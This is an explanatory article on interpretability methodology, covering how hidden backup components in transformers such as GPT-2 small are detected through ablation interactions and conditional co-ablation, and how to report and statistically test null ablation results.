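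The same applies to the backup name movers, which make up five of the seven IOI heads that follow the law. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the backups one at a time in the intact model reveals little about their role, which becomes clear only once the name movers are removed. The backups have negative gains, so they contribute less while the name movers are working. In such cases, an ablation can still hide how much the intact model relied on the ablated component, even if the backup's response is perfectly linear.

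The experiments could also have missed components that switch on in response to damage. They covered only units with recognisable truth-related outputs in one verdict task, plus ten heads in one small model. Swapping the core's signal also preserves whatever the core outputs on both statements, so the experiments would have missed a component that responds only when this shared output disappears. The paper acknowledges that a unit could have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

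Ordinary ablations often go outside the range in which the law holds. For one of the two core name movers in GPT-2 small, mean ablation produced a dose beyond ±1 on 40% of the prompt pairs, compared with 8% for the other. A better test for recruitment would reduce a component's entire output in small steps and look for later components that stay flat at first and then rise sharply.

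## How can hidden backups be found?

If a researcher already suspects that one component backs up another, ablating both is a simple test. Knowing which components to ablate together is harder, because until the component it backs up is ablated, a backup can look exactly like a component that does nothing.

### Why rankings of single components fail

Most methods for finding important components score each one separately in the intact model, using its activation, the gradient of the output with respect to it, or the effect of ablating it alone. Gong and colleagues prove that no score built from these three quantities can always tell a backup from an irrelevant component. The proof is a small invented model. Let q be 1 while the primary component works and 0 once a researcher has ablated it. Components b and n both have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. With a full answer worth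 3 points, the score is

score = 3 × [q + (1 − q) × b].

Component n does not appear in the formula, so it never affects the score. When q is 1, the term containing b is 0, so the score is 3 whatever the value of b. Both components have an activation of 1, a gradient of 0 and an ablation effect of 0, so any ranking based on these numbers must treat them alike. When q is 0, the score is 3b, so ablating b lowers it from 3 to 0, while ablating n still changes nothing.

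The proof covers only scores computed from each component in isolation. The intact model may still contain clues about how components relate to one another. When Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how closely their output size rose and fell with that of the name movers, the backup name movers ranked near the top. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the correct name worked about equally well. But the first method requires knowing which heads are the name movers, and the second requires knowing what name movers do.

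### Interactions between components

The interaction of two components is the part of their joint effect that their single effects don't account for:

interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B).

An effect here is the drop in the answer score after an ablation. The table shows four ways A and B could together supply 3 points.

| How the model uses A and B | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of both | Interaction |
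|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their contributions add up | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Each partly covers for the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | +2 |
| The answer requires both | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

A positive interaction indicates a hidden backup. In the last row, the interaction is negative because the first ablation already destroys the answer, so the second can do no further damage.

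Ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers lowers the logit margin by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Ablating both groups together lowers it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Neither group shows any redundancy when ablated alone, so even ablating all eight backups at once would not have revealed their role without also ablating the name movers.

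Testing pairs can still miss backups. If any one of three components can supply the answer, ablating one or two of them has no effect, and only ablating all three lowers the score. The three-way interaction is the joint effect of ablating all three minus the three single effects and the three pairwise interactions. Here the subtracted terms are all 0, so the interaction is the full 3 points. The same definition extends to sets of any size.

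Each component can be either ablated or left alone, so n components have 2^n combinations. Twelve components have 4,096. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, which could all be tested given enough time, but they have more than 10^43 combinations in total, which is too many to test.

### Restoring components instead of removing them

One way to find a hidden backup is to run the ablation experiment in reverse. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call two components an OR gate if either is enough to produce the answer, and an AND gate if both are needed. Ablating one component at a time in an intact run exposes AND gates but misses OR gates. Chen and colleagues therefore also start from a run on altered text, where all the activations are uninformative, and restore one connection at a time to its intact value. This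 brings the answer back if the connection is one side of an OR gate, but not if it is one side of an AND gate.

Connections that only the restoring search finds belong to OR gates, those that only the ablating search finds belong to AND gates, and those that both find are additive, meaning that their effects add up independently. Using both searches takes roughly twice as many runs as the usual search. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, and the AND gates usually joined components with different functions, as we would expect if the labels are right. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, the comparison will mislabel some additive connections as parts of gates, so Chen and colleagues had both searches keep the same number.

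Restoring copies an activation from the intact run, so it can miss some kinds of backup. In the standby version of the two-head example, head B writes nothing while head A is working. B's intact value is therefore 0, and restoring it cannot bring back the answer. The method should still find the backup when both heads write the answer in the intact run.

### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation, a method from Gong and colleagues, can find both kinds. The researcher supplies a primary set of components whose backups they want to find, and treats all other components as candidate backups.

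1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and measure how much the logits change from step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

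A backup whose effect grows from 0 to 3 scores 3, while a head with an effect of 4 in both conditions scores 0, although it would rank above the backup if the researcher looked only at step 4.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Raising every logit by the same amount affects neither the model's predictions nor the variance. The researcher can compute the variance without knowing the right answer.

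With 141 candidate heads, the procedure takes 283 ablations, each run on the same set of prompts. It avoids the exponential search because the growth in a candidate's effect already adds up all its interactions with the primary set. If the primary set is A and B, the change in candidate u's effect on the logits is

interaction(u, A) + interaction(u, B) + interaction(u, A, B).

The method measures this sum but not its individual terms, so positive and negative terms can cancel, and the researcher doesn't learn which member of the primary set was backed up by u.

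### How well does it find known backups?

Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the primary set and checked whether the eight documented backups ranked above the other heads. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 is chance).

| Ranking of the 141 heads | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
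| Best gradient estimate of each head's effect in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, with the wrong heads as primary set | about 0.40 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. Gong and colleagues got 0.938 when they made the same before-and-after comparison with gradient estimates instead of real ablations.

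For the last row, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how much they changed the output. Ablating these sets did not expose the backups, so the method seems to detect a response to losing the name movers specifically, rather than to damage in general. The method works better when the primary set is missing heads than when it includes extra ones. A single name mover was enough for a score of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set reduced the score to 0.74.

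A score of 0.941 still leaves many false leads, because only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups. Four of them ranked in the top eight and six in the top 20. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be undocumented backups. After the name movers were ablated, holding the top eight heads at their intact outputs reduced the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups. But holding heads chosen by a gradient score, none of them documented backups, reduced it by 1.36, so a large reduction doesn't identify a backup either.

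### Weaker evidence outside one circuit

Gong and colleagues had a list of backups to check against only for GPT-2 small's name movers. For four other groups of heads in the same model, they measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair by holding its output at its value in the intact model. The method's ranking agreed only weakly with this measure in 11 of 12 tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

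They also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on predicting tokens in repeated random sequences. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads, and each method picked ten more heads to ablate with them. The heads picked by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in all eight models, 6.7 times as much on average across model families. But an intact-state gradient method averaged 6.9 times, so this test gives no reason to prefer the conditional method. It is also a poor test for backups, because heads that already matter in the intact model also add to the joint damage.

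The method requires the researcher to already know a primary set, a limit that better testing would not remove. A researcher who has just obtained a null result for a head can use that head as the primary set. Without such a candidate, they would have to repeat the procedure for every component, and would still miss backups that respond only when several components fail together.

Second, the candidates are ablated one at a time. Suppose B and C can each replace A. With A gone, ablating either one changes nothing because the other remains, so neither shows any growth in its effect. A response spread over many components is also hard to find this way, since each contributes only a little. In Pythia-12B, where Gupta and colleagues found 34 heads sharing most of the positive response, a ranking of single heads might not make any one stand out.

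### Testing every combination in a small group

A group of twelve neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so all of them can be tested. Yavuz did this for several such groups. For the neurons behind the capital-city answers, the effects were almost perfectly additive and no pair interacted noticeably, so there was no sign that any neuron in that group was a backup for another.

The results for two-step questions were less clear-cut. One question asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer Scar, a model must first identify the main character as Simba, which is the intermediate step. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question that asks only for the main character. Replacing all 12 made three small models prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. On 17 of those 28, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough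 to produce this effect.

These separate subsets are not necessarily backups. If the margin is 1.5 and each of four neurons lowers it by 1, any two of them will change the answer, so two separate pairs each suffice even though no neurons interact. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the study's threshold. Separate subsets appeared in 13 of 15 questions with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results.

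An exhaustive search can also find only the backups in the group it starts from. Yavuz tested all 4,096 combinations of a group of neurons, but selected those neurons by their single effects and gradients in the intact model. A fully dormant backup would score zero on both and be left out of the search.

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied eight triples of dictionary features in Geneformer, a transformer that reads the gene activity of single cells. For each triple, Kendiukhov ablated each feature alone, each pair, and all three together, and measured the effects on features in a later layer. On average, ablating a pair had 0.74 times the summed effect of ablating its two members separately. For triples, the ratio was about 0.59. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 0.14% of cases.

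Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but a hidden backup would produce an interaction of the opposite sign. If two features each have an effect of 1 and together have an effect of 1.48, the interaction is −0.52. Ablating either feature alone already has a substantial effect, so single ablations did not hide these features. Kendiukhov also infers that the model has no mechanisms that require several features at once. The data don't support this, because such a mechanism would produce a joint effect below the sum of the individual effects, as in the last row of the interaction table. The results are better read as evidence against mutual backup within these eight triples, at least as far as it can be measured in the later features.

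### Deleting a circuit and searching again

A researcher can also delete everything that seems to matter for a task and look for a replacement. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using a task that depends on whether a noun is animate. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should favour a person such as "engineer", while after "The bridge was flooded by the" it should favour a thing such as "storm". In each of four models, they found a circuit of connections that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. When they deleted that circuit and repeated the search on the rest of the model, the best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model.

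Deleting only the 20 most important connections gave nearly the same outcome, with new circuits restoring 1.6% to 5.6% of the difference. Deleting other sets of 20 highly ranked connections did much less damage, and even the most damaging of these deletions left 58% of the difference in place. This is good evidence that the top 20 connections are necessary for the task as tested.

This result is weaker evidence about how often such a search would find a backup that exists. Ablating the 20 connections in the full model had already left only 1.4% to 5.6% of the difference, so there was little remaining behaviour for a backup to explain. Rediscovery would be more informative after a null result, when the model still performs the task and some other part of it must be responsible. The deletion may also have removed too much. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most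 important, and if the search deleted it, any backup that relies on the same layer would have failed as well.

Punzo and colleagues note that their result does not rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that would appear only with different data or a different search objective.

### Many circuits for one task

Researchers often take a risk by treating a component as dispensable because a circuit can perform the task without it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) show why in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for a circuit that performs the IOI task in GPT-2 small with all connections outside it set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both chose the right name every time. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

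The second circuit did not act as a backup when the first was deleted from the full model. Accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, although more than 90% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. The second circuit works when everything else is silenced, but evidently not alongside what remains of the model. Deleting the first circuit also removed the 96 connections the two share, which may have contributed to the drop. Either way, a component's absence from a working circuit does not show that the full model can do without it.

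The parts of a circuit that works in isolation may behave differently in the intact model. The smallest circuit Chen, Jin and colleagues found has three connections, running from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output, and it is right 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppressing head. In the intact model, it attends to the correct name and so suppresses it. In the small circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends evenly to the whole sentence. The wrong name appears twice, so the head would suppress it more than the correct one.

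In the full model, removing any one of these three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Taken at face value, the model can do without any one connection only if the other two remain. This is hard to explain as ordinary redundancy, because the three connections form a single chain and removing any one breaks it. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, and the logit margin might have shown an effect from the single removals.

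The circuit a search returns can also depend on incidental details of the search. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated runs on words of similar frequency, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate mechanisms.

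Bayat Makou and colleagues used a search that removes connections one at a time and restores a connection unless removing it does little harm. If either of two connections is enough, the search discards whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. The discarded connection had a null result only because the other was still there, and testing them in the opposite order would have discarded the other instead. A claim that a component is dispensable therefore has to specify which other components were intact when the researcher removed it.

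## Could the experiment have detected an effect that matters?

An ablation can also seem to do nothing because the experiment used too few prompts. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit margin by an average of 0.10 over 100 prompts, with a p-value of 0.32. This means that if the head had no effect, 32% of such experiments would give an average at least this far from zero. The result is therefore unsurprising if the head has no effect, but it is equally unsurprising if the true effect is 0.20, because 0.10 is halfway between zero and 0.20.

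Researchers in other fields routinely mistake a non-significant difference for no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, cites a finding that about 38% of articles with non-significant results in one psychology journal concluded that there was no effect. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring every possible case. Researchers can only show that the effect is smaller than some stated size.

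### The smallest effect an experiment can detect

For each prompt, the paired difference is the logit margin in the intact run minus the margin in the ablated run. The standard error measures how much the average difference would vary from one sample of prompts to the next. It equals the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If the standard deviation is 1.0 and there are 100 prompts, the standard error is 1.0/√100 = 0.1. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, or about ±0.2. An average of 0.10 then has an interval from −0.10 to 0.30, so the result is consistent with anything from the head lowering the margin by 0.1 to the head raising it by 0.3.

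Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. At the usual 5% threshold, the average has to be at least 0.196 from zero. If the true effect is exactly 0.196, about half of all samples fall short, so the power is only 50%. Raising it to 80% requires a true effect another 0.84 standard errors further out:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / √n ≈ 2.8 standard errors.

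With 100 prompts, the minimum detectable effect is 0.28, and halving it takes four times as many prompts. The formula describes the experiment's design, not its result. *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of conversational agents, warns that a null result does not rule out every effect above the minimum detectable one. For example, an average effect of 0.15 over the 100 prompts would not be significant, but its confidence interval would reach 0.35, which is above the 0.28 minimum.

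Whether a minimum detectable effect of 0.28 is small enough depends on how large the effect could have been. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) makes this comparison for a null result about prompting AI agents in a market to act strategically. In one setting, the minimum detectable effect was 0.36 and the median error was 0.69, so the experiment could have detected a drop in error of about half. In another, the minimum detectable effect was 0.38 and the median error was only 0.28, so the experiment might have missed even the complete elimination of the error. Similarly, if a head's direct effect is 0.25, an ablation experiment with a minimum detectable effect of 0.28 could easily miss the loss of that entire effect, even with no self-repair.

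Two components can also fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold when their effects are nearly the same. If one has an effect of 0.21 and the other 0.18, only the first is significant, though they differ by only 0.03. Reblitz-Richardson withdrew a finding that rested on a comparison like this. With 11 pairs of prompts, one patch passed its detection threshold and another did not, which suggested that they carried different kinds of information. With 23 pairs, the better-supported conclusion was that a patch restricted to moral directions moved refusal less than the full patch did, which is a difference of degree.

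Researchers can calculate the minimum detectable effect before a large experiment from the standard deviation in a small pilot. Sometimes the calculation shows that more data would not help. For Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson wanted to compare two ratios, but the confidence interval on the difference between them ran from −2.3 to 4.9 because the refusal score in the denominator was saturated. No feasible number of prompts would have fixed this. Huang switched to log-probability because of a simpler case of the same problem, an accuracy of 0% on addition.

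### Showing that an effect is small

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then needs evidence to reject the assumption that the true effect is at least that large in either direction. Lakens recommends doing this with two one-sided tests. With a margin of ±0.15, one test has to reject a true effect of −0.15 or lower and the other a true effect of +0.15 or higher, each at the 5% level. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.15 and +0.15.

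With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.0, the 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.1 ≈ 0.16 either side of the average. It is too wide to fit inside ±0.15 even if the average is exactly zero, so this experiment could never have shown equivalence. If the true effect is zero, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × standard deviation / margin)² = (2.927 × 1.0 / 0.15)² ≈ 381.

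The factor is 1.282 because the test fails if the average is too far above or too far below zero, and 80% power allows each to happen in only 10% of experiments. The number of prompts needed rises quickly if the true effect isn't zero. An effect of 0.05 is well inside the margin, but showing that it is inside with 80% power takes about 620 prompts.

Significance and equivalence are separate questions, so an experiment can have four outcomes. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1.0 and a margin of ±0.15.

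| Prompts | Average effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 | −0.06 to 0.26 | Undetermined |
| 400 | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.10 | Equivalent to zero |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.38 | Different from zero |
| 2,500 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Different from zero, but too small to matter |

Most null results from ablations with small samples belong in the first row, and "no effect" is a fair description only of the second.

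The margin is hard to choose because few theories of a model's mechanism predict how large an effect should be. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect their resources let them detect. The conclusion then makes clear that a small study can rule out only large effects. Researchers should fix the margin in advance and state it with the conclusion. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none came with a numerical margin declared beforehand.

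### When the answer either changes or doesn't

Suppose an ablation leaves the model's answer unchanged on all 100 prompts. The usual standard error is zero because the sample has no variation, but this doesn't mean the estimate is exact. If the ablation changed the answer on 3% of all such prompts, the chance of seeing no changes in 100 independent prompts would be 0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%. The data therefore exclude rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but lower rates remain possible. In general, if there are no changes in n prompts, the upper limit is about 3/n.

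For tiny samples, the limit is very loose. When none of the seven refusals in Reblitz-Richardson's study reversed, the rule gave an upper limit of 43%. An exact calculation gives 35%, so the true reversal rate could still be one in three.

Any answers that change can change in either direction, so we can score each prompt +1 if the ablation makes a right answer wrong, −1 if it makes a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. When the two kinds of change are about equally common, the standard deviation of these scores is close to the square root of the share of prompts with nonzero scores. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points, but 17.66% of answers changed between right and wrong. The standard deviation is therefore √0.1766 ≈ 0.42, and the formula above requires about 3,780 problems to show equivalence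 within 2 points. Singh's figure is 2,730, but the formula behind it accounts for chance error in only one direction, and that many problems would give about 60% power if the true difference were zero.

When an experiment runs each task under both conditions, ignoring the pairing makes the experiment look less sensitive than it is. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which studies how AI agents recover when their tools fail silently, reports several null results from 114 pairs of runs. It gives minimum detectable effects of 17 to 19 percentage points and rightly says that the results do not show equivalence. But three of its confidence intervals extend only about 5 to 9 points either side of the estimate, which implies minimum detectable effects of roughly 8 to 13 points. The published figures therefore probably don't fully account for the pairing.

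### A null result with a tight bound

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) shows what a large sample can establish. Ferrara altered activations inside language models, asked the models whether their computation had changed, and compared their answers with those from unaltered runs. The measure was the probability of ranking an altered run above an unaltered one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

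Across 11,216 pairs of runs from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the models scored about 0.5007. The equivalence test bounds their advantage over guessing below 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level and below 0.15 points at p < 0.0001, but it could not exclude an advantage of 0.10 points (p = 0.081). The 95% interval for a related measure excluded zero, so by a conventional test, the models can detect the changes, but this means little when the advantage is so small.

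The method could have detected a real ability to report such changes. Ferrara trained a version of Qwen to report them, and it classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly. Linear probes on the original models' activations also distinguished altered from unaltered runs, with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. The activations therefore contained the information, but the models' yes-or-no answers did not reflect it.

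The bound covers only sampling uncertainty under one scoring rule. Ferrara left out pairs in which the software couldn't interpret the model's answer. Counting those answers as no detection moved the related measure from +0.004 to −0.122, because uninterpretable answers were more common in altered runs. The result also depends on which output one measures, so even a very tight null on one metric can coexist with an effect on another. In a smaller experiment, Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in unaltered ones. A ranking based on confidence scored 0.647.

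Ferrara did not fix a margin in advance, but reported the tightest one that the data would pass. For a positive estimate, this is

tightest margin = estimate + 1.645 × standard error.

Every data set passes an equivalence test at some margin. The 400 prompts with an average effect of 0.30 would pass at ±0.39, and the 100 prompts with an average of 0.10 would pass at ±0.27. If a researcher sees the second result and then declares the head "equivalent to zero within ±0.27", the declaration adds nothing, because choosing the margin this way would let them declare equivalence whatever the data. The 0.27 is still useful as an upper limit on the effect, but calling the effect negligible requires a separate reason to think that anything below that limit is too small to matter. Ferrara's reason is that no monitoring system could use an advantage of about one extra correct ranking per thousand. This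 is easy to accept because hardly anyone would have chosen a stricter margin beforehand, but it would be much harder to accept for a limit of 5 percentage points.

### Checking the results along the way

The formulas so far assume that the average follows a bell curve, which can be a poor approximation when a few prompts have very large effects. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality that needs no such assumption, provided that the prompts are independent and each score lies between 0 and 1. To estimate the average to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

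n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the formula gives log(40)/0.005 ≈ 738 prompts. This is conservative because the formula allows for the most variable scores possible.

A logit margin has no upper or lower limit, so a researcher has to clip it to use this guarantee. Clipping can distort a null result. If a component raises the score by 0.2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest, clipping the negative values to zero turns an average effect of zero into 0.1. Rescaling a range that includes negative values avoids this.

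Asiaee warns that the sample size calculation does not justify checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they are favourable. Each check gives the average another opportunity to fall inside the margin by chance. A conventional null result is even easier to get, because a test on 20 prompts will usually fail to reach significance and the researcher can stop there.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that together have at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size, so the researcher can check the result after every prompt. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points. At 738 prompts, its half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05. A version that adapts to the variation in the data is much narrower. Asiaee tested how well 13 heads of GPT-2 small restore the IOI behaviour on corrupted prompts. Showing that they restore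 at least 90% of it took 1,875 prompts with the simple version and 102 with the adaptive one.

A researcher can also plan a few looks in advance and demand stronger evidence at the early ones. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, where they test which details of an application, such as the applicant's religion, change a model's decision. If they were testing a single hypothesis, their rule would require an effect of about 3.9 standard errors after a quarter of the data, compared with 1.96 at the end. They also stop testing a detail once it has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. This saves computation but does not show that the detail has no influence. Their results tables label a detail "n.s." for a given model both when it missed significance and when they never tested it on that model, so the label is not evidence of no effect.

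### How many independent prompts are there?

All these calculations count independent prompts, and an experiment may have far fewer of those than it has runs. Suppose that the 100 prompts come from 10 sentence templates, each filled with 10 pairs of names, and that half the variance in the ablation's effect is between templates. The effective sample size is

100 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 18.

The standard error rises from 0.1 to about 0.23, and the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.66. Adding more names to each template helps only a little, because even with unlimited names the effective sample size would be 20. Adding templates helps more and supports a conclusion about a wider range of sentences.

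Repeating each prompt with different random seeds has a similar limit. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.8 and between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 0.6 (1.0 combined), running each of 100 prompts ten times gives a standard error of √(0.8² + 0.6²/10)/√100 ≈ 0.082. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would give 0.032 and make the confidence interval far too narrow. Repetition can still be worthwhile when most of the variation is within prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which sampling more responses per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. But repetition doesn't help when the metric is a logit margin and the ablation has no random element, because every run of a prompt gives the same value.

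The remedy is to count and resample the independent units. *MOSAIC* averages each question's test cases before calculating its minimum detectable effects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measures how research proposals' scores change when a newer model replaces an older one as the judge. It doesn't count 62 retitled versions of its proposals as extra samples, and it calculates intervals by resampling whole proposals. Tokens from the same document can also resemble one another, so *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* draws its three sets of data from separate blocks of text, with no article appearing in more than one set.

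### Scanning many components

If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affected a task, testing each at the 5% level would produce about seven significant results on average. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes real effects harder to detect. With 100 prompts and a threshold of 0.05/144, the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.28 to 0.44, and getting it back to 0.28 takes about 250 prompts. "Not significant after correction" is therefore weaker evidence that an effect is small than "not significant" in a test of one head.

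Equivalence tests also need a correction when a researcher scans many heads and reports the ones that pass. A head whose true effect equals the margin has up to a 5% chance of passing, so 144 such heads could produce about seven false findings of equivalence. Asiaee recommends either correcting the intervals for the number of components scanned or stating that the researcher selected the results after the scan and that the intervals are optimistic.

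Circuit searches combine many noisy estimates into a single list of the parts of a model that matter. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable those lists are. They first ablated individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half its average effect. For gradient estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

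This variation alone would not hide a strong connection. If the standard deviation is half the average effect, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of only 5% of that effect. The problem is probably weak connections near the cutoff for inclusion, because a small change in the estimate can determine whether they appear in the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues then ran gradient-based searches on 100 resampled versions of each data set, drawing prompts with replacement. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in either. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of 100 connections each means sharing about 72. Drawing new data sets from the same generators gave an overlap of 0.790, so resampling with replacement may exaggerate the instability somewhat,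 perhaps because each resample repeats some prompts and omits others. The choice of method sometimes mattered more. For one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how the search estimated and combined effects reduced the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.086.

A component missing from one circuit may therefore appear in the next. The share of resamples in which the search selected the component is more informative than its absence from a single circuit. A head that appears in none of 100 circuits is a better candidate for a null result than one that appears in 45 but is missing from the published one. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

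### Averages that hide opposite effects

A component can even pass an equivalence test when its effects on different prompts cancel out. If an ablation raises the logit margin by 1.0 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1.0 on the rest, the standard deviation of the effect is 1.0, as in the worked example above. With 381 prompts and equivalence bounds of ±0.15, the component would therefore pass about 80% of the time, even though ablating it changes the margin by 1.0 on every prompt.

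Singh found this kind of cancellation throughout published evaluations of compressed models. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. In the comparison of two compression methods, 9.12% of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled. Uneven self-repair can produce the same pattern in an ablation.

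Researchers without room for a histogram of the paired differences can report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and the share of prompts on which the margin moved by more than a stated amount in each direction. For yes-or-no outcomes, they can report how many prompts changed in each direction, not only the net change. The rule for zero counts applies here too. If the margin doesn't move by more than 1.0 on any of 381 independent prompts, the true share of prompts with a larger change is probably below 0.8%.

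The average absolute effect is positive for almost any ablation, so it needs a matched control. With zero or mean ablation, the change on each prompt is exact for that prompt and replacement value. With resample ablation, part of the spread across prompts comes from which other input supplied the replacement. Repeating the ablation with several replacements per prompt separates this part from differences between the prompts themselves, because a prompt on which the component matters should show a similar effect each time.

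If the effects do go in opposite directions, the researcher should next find out which prompts fall on each side. Zhang and Yang divided their proposals into thirds by quality and found that the difference between the older and newer Gemma judges changed sign from one third to another. A researcher who notices a split like this only after looking at the results should confirm it on new prompts, because anyone who tries enough groupings will eventually find a split by chance.

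## What must be shown and reported before claiming that a component has no effect?

A narrow interval around zero shows that a component's average total effect is small. The ablation may still have missed its target, left copies of the information in place or caused other components to compensate. A paper that reports "no effect" should therefore give readers enough detail to check for each of these problems. Several researchers have published checklists that help, but none has become standard in the field.

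### Published checklists

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability lacks a widely enforced standard for auditing experiments. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that the community can revise, and cite the MIAME rules in biology, which specify what a report on gene-activity measurements must contain. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

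Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They note that a null result from ablating a probed variable may mean only that the representation is spread out. None of the ten papers they audited had a section listing its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They also found no such section in another 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

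In the most useful checklist for null results, Reblitz-Richardson asks researchers to state the minimum detectable effect in the same sentence as every null result. For example, researchers should report that they detected no alignment between two directions above a cosine of 0.10, at a position where 5% of random comparisons exceed 0.41, rather than claim a "dissociation". The checklist draws on six failures in one research programme, and Reblitz-Richardson points out that it can include only failures that somebody caught. An earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but the ratio fell to about 2 after a correction for the size of the activations. A fresh rereading of the results, rather than the checklist, exposed this error.

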